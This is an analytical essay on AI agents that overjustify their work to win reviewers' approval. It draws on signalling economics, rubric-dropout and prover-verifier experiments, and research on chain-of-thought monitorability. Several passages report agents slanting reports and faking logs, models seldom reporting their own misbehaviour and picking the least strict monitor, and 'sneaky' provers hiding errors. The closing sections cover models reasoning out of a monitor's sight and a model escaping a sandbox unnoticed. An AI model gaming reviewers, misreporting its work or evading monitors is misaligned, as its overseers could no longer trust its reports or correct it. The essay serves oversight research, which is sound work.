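Dropout made little difference to the best score, but quality fell less afterwards. On science questions, quality still fell 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. A developer who could afford the stronger judge would do better to stop training near the peak, around step 200, than to use dropout and continue to step 600. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when quality has started to fall.

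Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. The method also works less well when several criteria repeat the same requirement. If three do, and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains seven times out of eight. Dropping similar criteria together reduces this to half the time, and it raised the largest model's late scores by a further 0.8 points on medical questions and 1.5 on science. Nearly all of these results come from one training run per setting, so the smaller differences may be noise.

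Without dropout, answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on science questions all of them ran to the length limit. This looks like display. To see which failure it was, we can treat the stronger judge as correct and use the equation behind Lang and colleagues' theorem. At the end of medical training without dropout, the training judge accepted 87.7% of the criteria and the stronger judge accepted 48.7%. The training judge wrongly accepted 41.5% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 2.5%, which accounts for the 39-point difference.

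With half the criteria dropped, wrongful acceptances fell to 37.9% and wrongful rejections were 3.1%. The training judge hardly ever underrated an answer, with or without dropout, so there was almost no unwarranted doubt for a display to remove. Rubric Dropout reduced inflated results here, but its effect on overjustification is unknown. There is reason to expect little effect, because dropping criteria at random leaves their average effect on the scores the same, apart from a constant factor, before the training method rescales them. A rubric that rewards unnecessary sections will therefore still reward them, though less consistently.

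### Rewarding an accurate report separately

The remaining approach keeps the agent's account of its work but changes how that account is rewarded. In December 2025, OpenAI described training models to write "confessions", in which a model reports on its own answer after giving it. Training rewards the confession for honesty and rewards the answer separately.

An agent that overjustified its work by running the same test five times on unchanged code could admit in the separate report that four of the runs were unnecessary, without lowering its task score. The developer would then learn about waste that the main report might not reveal.

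But separate rewards don't by themselves stop the agent from wasting effort. In the bug example, the quiet fix appears to be worth 7 and the demonstrated fix 8. If reviewers rate the task without reading the separate report, those ratings stay the same and training still favours the demonstration. If reviewers read the report and believe it, the quiet fix rises to 10 and becomes the better choice. But then the task's rating depends on the report, so the agent has a reason to slant it.

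The strength of that reason depends on how often someone checks. An agent that has tried and failed to fix the bug would get 0 for admitting it, and 10 for reporting a success that the reviewer believes. If the developer inspects one run in ten at random, the penalty for a false report has to exceed 100 points before honesty scores higher on average. If the developer inspects every second run, a penalty of just over 20 points would be enough. The inspections also have to show whether the fix works, because a grader that can't tell would reward confident reports just as reviewers already do.

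## Is costly display ever worth its price?

Lang and colleagues' definition counts as a loss any work that an agent gives up to display its effort. A developer might still gladly accept that loss, just as companies pay for audits. Filan and Emmons discussed this in their 2024 interview, and economists have studied similar trade-offs for decades.

### A tax on caution

Filan argued that someone who has to design the next AI system may welcome an agent that puts extra effort into showing its work. The agent would not need to make that effort if reviewers had no reason to suspect it of deception.

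Emmons agreed that overjustification is a kind of tax. He first called it a tax on paranoia, then withdrew the word "paranoia" because reviewers' suspicion may be reasonable. Unless reviewers also overrate the agent, the loss from overjustification can't exceed the amount by which they underrate good work done without a display of effort.

Emmons gave a second reason for display. Early in training, an agent may not know what people want. If it acts where they can't see, it may have to show them what it did before they can give it correct feedback. Filan pointed out that this effort is part of learning, whereas the tax on caution remains after training has settled. In practice the two are hard to separate, since an agent that earned its ratings by displaying its work will probably keep displaying it.

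Emmons, who saw a trade-off here rather than a new danger, described overjustification as the counterpart of deception, a "force for good" in training that rewards an agent for correcting people's beliefs. This seems right, but the agent's incentive, as Emmons put it, is to inform people about what it is doing well. It gains nothing by revealing a fault, so this incentive can correct unfair suspicion but can't expose bad work. Deception can also bring more reward. In the NumPy example, once the reviewer's trust passes 0.3, the agent gets more reward by skipping the installation than by proving that it worked.

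Models rarely seem to volunteer bad news. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to AI or human monitors. On average, they reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it, mostly minor ones, and never the most serious. Stronger instructions to use the tools produced more calls but no reports of serious misbehaviour. When the models reported, they chose the least strict monitor. The study doesn't show that training on approval caused this, but it suggests that developers shouldn't count on voluntary display to reveal failures.

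### What the true return leaves out

Filan's argument depends on a developer learning something from one run that improves a later decision, but the formal definition doesn't count that benefit. The true return covers a single task, and Lang and colleagues assume a "stateless" reviewer, who carries nothing like a mood or a memory from one rating to the next.

A variation on the bug example shows how much this can matter. The developer knows that an agent fixes 70% of the bugs it receives. A working fix is again worth 10. The agent can demonstrate a fix only if it works, and the demonstration takes away 2. This time the developer also has to decide whether to release the software. Releasing it with the bug would lose 20, but a colleague can check it first, which takes away 3.

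If the agent writes only one-line reports, the developer would lose an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 on each fix by releasing every fix unchecked, so the developer pays 3 to check each one. If the agent demonstrates its successes, the developer can release those fixes and hold back the rest without checking any.

| Average per task | One-line reports | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| True return of the task alone | 7 | 5.6 |
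| Cost of checking before release | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 5.6 |

The demonstrating agent overjustifies its work by the definition, because it lowers the true return from 7 to 5.6 and stops the developer from underrating successful fixes. But the developer is better off by 1.6. If we extend the task to include the release, demonstrating becomes the better policy and is no longer overjustification. So whether a display counts as waste depends partly on where we decide the task ends.

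The benefit of demonstrations shrinks as the agent improves. If the agent fixes a share q of bugs, demonstrations take away 2q per task on average and save either 3 or 20 × (1 − q), whichever is smaller. The loss and the saving are equal when q is about 91%. Above that, the developer would do better to release everything and accept an occasional failure.

Demonstrations also help a developer who has just started using an agent and doesn't know q. After 32 successful fixes in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that the agent succeeds more than 91% of the time on similar bugs. From then on, each demonstration loses more than it saves. Filan's case for display is therefore strongest for a new agent or an unfamiliar kind of task. But training rewarded the agent for demonstrating every fix, so it continues to do so after the Demonstrations stop being useful.

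To be worth showing, information also has to be able to change a decision. In the example of the doctoral student, 45 more minutes on last week's work would be worthwhile if they revealed a mistake that made the next step pointless, but would only use up the meeting if the advisor would have given the same advice anyway.

Some of the decisions that benefit from a detailed log come much later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes three uses of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigator may need a log that seemed useless when the agent wrote it, but that log can sit in storage without taking up anyone's attention until something goes wrong. The verbose NumPy log lowered the true return because a reviewer had to look at it.

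Whether display is worth its price also depends on what it would cost to get the same information another way. Emmons suggested building tools that let people examine what an agent did on their computer, and noted that these also cost developers' time. If such a tool costs $50,000 to build and each run's display wastes 10 cents, the tool pays for itself after 500,000 runs. A large company could reach that number quickly, while a small one might reasonably put up with the display.

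### Why costly signals can be honest

So far we have assumed that only a working fix could produce the demonstration, which would make it trustworthy. Filan noticed a resemblance to economists' well-known account of when people can trust a display. Emmons said that he and his co-authors hadn't consciously drawn on that account.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes employers who can't see how able a job applicant is but can see how much education the applicant has. In a simple version of the model, an able worker produces 2 and a less able worker produces 1. Education doesn't increase what either produces, but each unit costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1, because able people find studying easier.

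Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The able worker gets the education because it costs 0.75 and earns an extra 1. The less able worker doesn't, because it would cost 1.5. Employers can tell the two apart, even though neither worker learned anything useful. If education cost both workers the same, both would make the same choice and employers couldn't tell them apart.

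A signal can be informative and still leave all workers worse off. If two thirds of workers are able, employers who could not see workers' education would pay everyone about 1.67. With the signal, able workers earn 2 but keep only 1.25 after paying for their education, and less able workers earn 1, so both groups would be better off if nobody had a diploma.

In Spence's model, the worker bears the burden of the signal, but in overjustification the human does. Emmons allowed that the agent could be described as bearing it, since it falls short of what its designers wanted. But training maximises the reviewer's estimate, and the agent loses nothing by that measure.

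Because the burden of a display falls on the human, it doesn't deter the agent from submitting bad work. In the earlier example of padded answers, padding raised the apparent value of correct and wrong answers by the same 1.5, so training would teach the agent to pad both. A wrong answer takes no more effort to pad than a right one, and the reader loses the same amount of time on each.

Readers also stop learning anything from such padding once they notice that the model pads every answer, though they still spend time reading it. If 60% of the answers are correct, a reader's confidence in a padded answer falls from 85% back to 60%. The answer then appears to be worth 6 − 1 = 5 after subtracting the reading time.

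The padding may continue even then, although the reader would gladly give it up. Short answers have become rare, so a reader may suspect that something is wrong with them. A reader who thinks a short answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct will value it at less than 5, so a model that stopped padding would get lower ratings.

A display of effort stays informative if it is hard or impossible for an agent to produce without doing good work. An agent can write "all tests pass" about any code, but a test log with exact commands and versions is much harder to fake because the developer can rerun the tests. If the fix is broken, the rerun will fail unless the tests miss the bug. An agent could write weak tests that its own broken fix would pass, so it is better to use tests that the user or another developer wrote. Developers can rerun the tests from a random sample of logs and skip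 the rest.

The verbose NumPy log is good evidence only if the computer writes it and the agent can't change it. A language model could type the same lines into its final report without installing anything.

### Paying for what people can see

Agents can also move effort away from work that nobody sees. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for employees with several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. If pay depends heavily on the measured duties, employees neglect the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. The employer pays the bonus and also loses the value of the neglected work.

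They argue that when an important duty is hard to measure, an employer may do best to pay a fixed salary, with no bonus even for duties that are easy to measure. Training on ratings has no exact equivalent of a fixed salary, because an agent learns from differences in its score. But developers can weaken the incentive by training for less time or by penalising the model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The agent would then gain less from display, but it would also learn less from correct ratings.

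More visibility can make an expert's decisions worse. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) distinguishes between information about an expert's actions and information about their results. When an employer can watch their actions, experts who want to seem able have a reason to ignore useful private knowledge and do what people expect an able expert to do. The employer gets worse decisions and finds it harder to judge the experts, because good and bad ones act alike.

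A coding agent could face the same pressure. It might see immediately that a bug comes from a misspelt variable name. If its reviewer reads every command but can't tell whether the fix works, the agent may get a better rating by first searching the whole project and reproducing the bug in three ways, as a careful programmer might. A weaker agent can take the same steps. As with the earlier test of whether checks are for show, telling the reviewer whether the fix works would remove most of the reward for these extra steps.

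Seeing results can also cause a problem. Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency*, a reply to the earlier literature, points out that it can push experts towards the choice most likely to be right, which isn't always the best one. For instance, an agent may be 80% sure that nobody uses a folder. Deleting an unused folder gains 1, and deleting one that somebody needs loses 20. Deletion would be right 80% of the time, but its average value is 0.8 − 4 = −3.2. A reviewer who scored only whether the agent had judged the folder correctly, rather than the actual gains and losses, would train it to delete.

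Results also can't reveal every harm. In the database example, an agent that accessed the private records could produce the same result as one that didn't. To catch that, someone has to see the agent's actions, or a record of them that the agent doesn't control.

### What checkable solutions have cost

Researchers have measured the trade-off in one kind of display, solutions that people can easily check. For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. A model rewarded only for correct final answers became accurate, but its solutions became hard to follow. It began solving each problem in several ways, and later its writing was largely unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were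 valid.

The researchers then added a much smaller model as a verifier and trained the two in alternating rounds. In each round, the verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct. The larger model, the prover, earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. Each new verifier also trained on the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds, which made it harder to fool.

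People could follow the helpful prover's final solutions as easily as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. But the helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. In a later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the two models' accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively.

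Whether it is worth giving up 20 percentage points of accuracy depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 and acting on a wrong one loses L. Users of the 80% model can't check its answers and accept them all, for an average value of 8 − 0.2L. Users of the 60% model catch nine mistakes in ten and accept every correct answer, for an average of 6 − 0.04L. The checkable model is better if L is above 12.5. But it makes twice as many mistakes, so it would never be better if its users caught only half of them.

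The size of the verifier also mattered. When the verifier used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues note that poor training settings might explain both results.

The method also produced a model that is good at making wrong work look right. Sneaky solutions from later rounds contained subtler errors, and people became worse at spotting them in a pilot study that had some design flaws. A developer using this method would want to keep the sneaky role out of the finished product.

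These models are far behind current ones, and the 20-point gap may reflect how the researchers set up the task. The prover had to find the answer and present the proof in the same text, so any reasoning that helped it but confused the verifier lowered its score. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two steps.

Kim and Lee did this with small open models. One model, the solver, trained only to get the right answer. A second, the translator, then rewrote its solution for a verifier and had to keep the same final answer. These were the results on 1,024 test problems:

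| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| One model doing both, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

It is unsurprising that the tax has almost vanished. The translator's job was to keep the solver's answer, and it did so 99.8% of the time, so accuracy could hardly have fallen. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the new solutions easier to check, which is the harder question. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. They also acknowledge that the single model did no separate reasoning before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score.

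Even if the method works, developers must pay for a second model to write out every solution. That may be worthwhile, since adding computing is usually easier than improving accuracy. The translation proves that the answer is right, but it doesn't record how the solver reached it. A proof is enough for a mathematics problem, but when an agent has access to a company's files, people may also need to know what it considered and did.

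### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading it gives people a valuable but fragile way to catch a model that intends to misbehave, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

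A model's written reasoning can be good evidence because the model needs it to do the task. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), monitoring works if, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the monitor can read the incriminating part. A model that has to write down its plan for a complicated theft can't easily hide that plan. Such reasoning is hard to fake, like the log of a test that anyone can rerun. It isn't overjustification, since the model would do worse without it.

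The evidence is weaker if the model can think without writing. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that models are increasingly able to do this. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

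AISI nevertheless concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. One of its tests shows why watching actions alone may not be enough. Researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

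AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says that some properties that monitors depend on are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. Developers may find this hard to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as they get better at predicting text, the skill they learn in the first stage of training. Some architecture changes had the same effect.

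Estimates of the drawbacks of keeping reasoning readable are still rough. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes splitting a model into modules so that developers can keep dangerous abilities separate and watch them. It estimates that similar designs have a cost disadvantage of only a few percentage points, but this figure is not a measurement of the proposed design. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between how well models reasoned and how easy they were to monitor. This suggests the two needn't conflict, but one of its small models became highly monitorable and lost substantial performance.

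Having reviewers reward readable reasoning would be risky, because the reasoning would then become another display, much as Google's accidental penalty changed what a model wrote more than what it did. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that needs no reviewer. It rewards reasoning for how much information it carries about the model's output, whether or not that output looks good. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of earlier training, and monitoring improved in all three.

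If readable reasoning adds 3% to the cost of a $100 run, it adds $3, so it breaks even if it helps prevent a $10,000 accident about once in 3,300 runs. Breaking even is easy while readable reasoning is a by-product of how models solve hard problems, because the extra cost is then close to zero. It becomes harder as models stop needing to write out their reasoning, since developers will have to choose between paying for text the model doesn't need and using a less capable model that still needs it.
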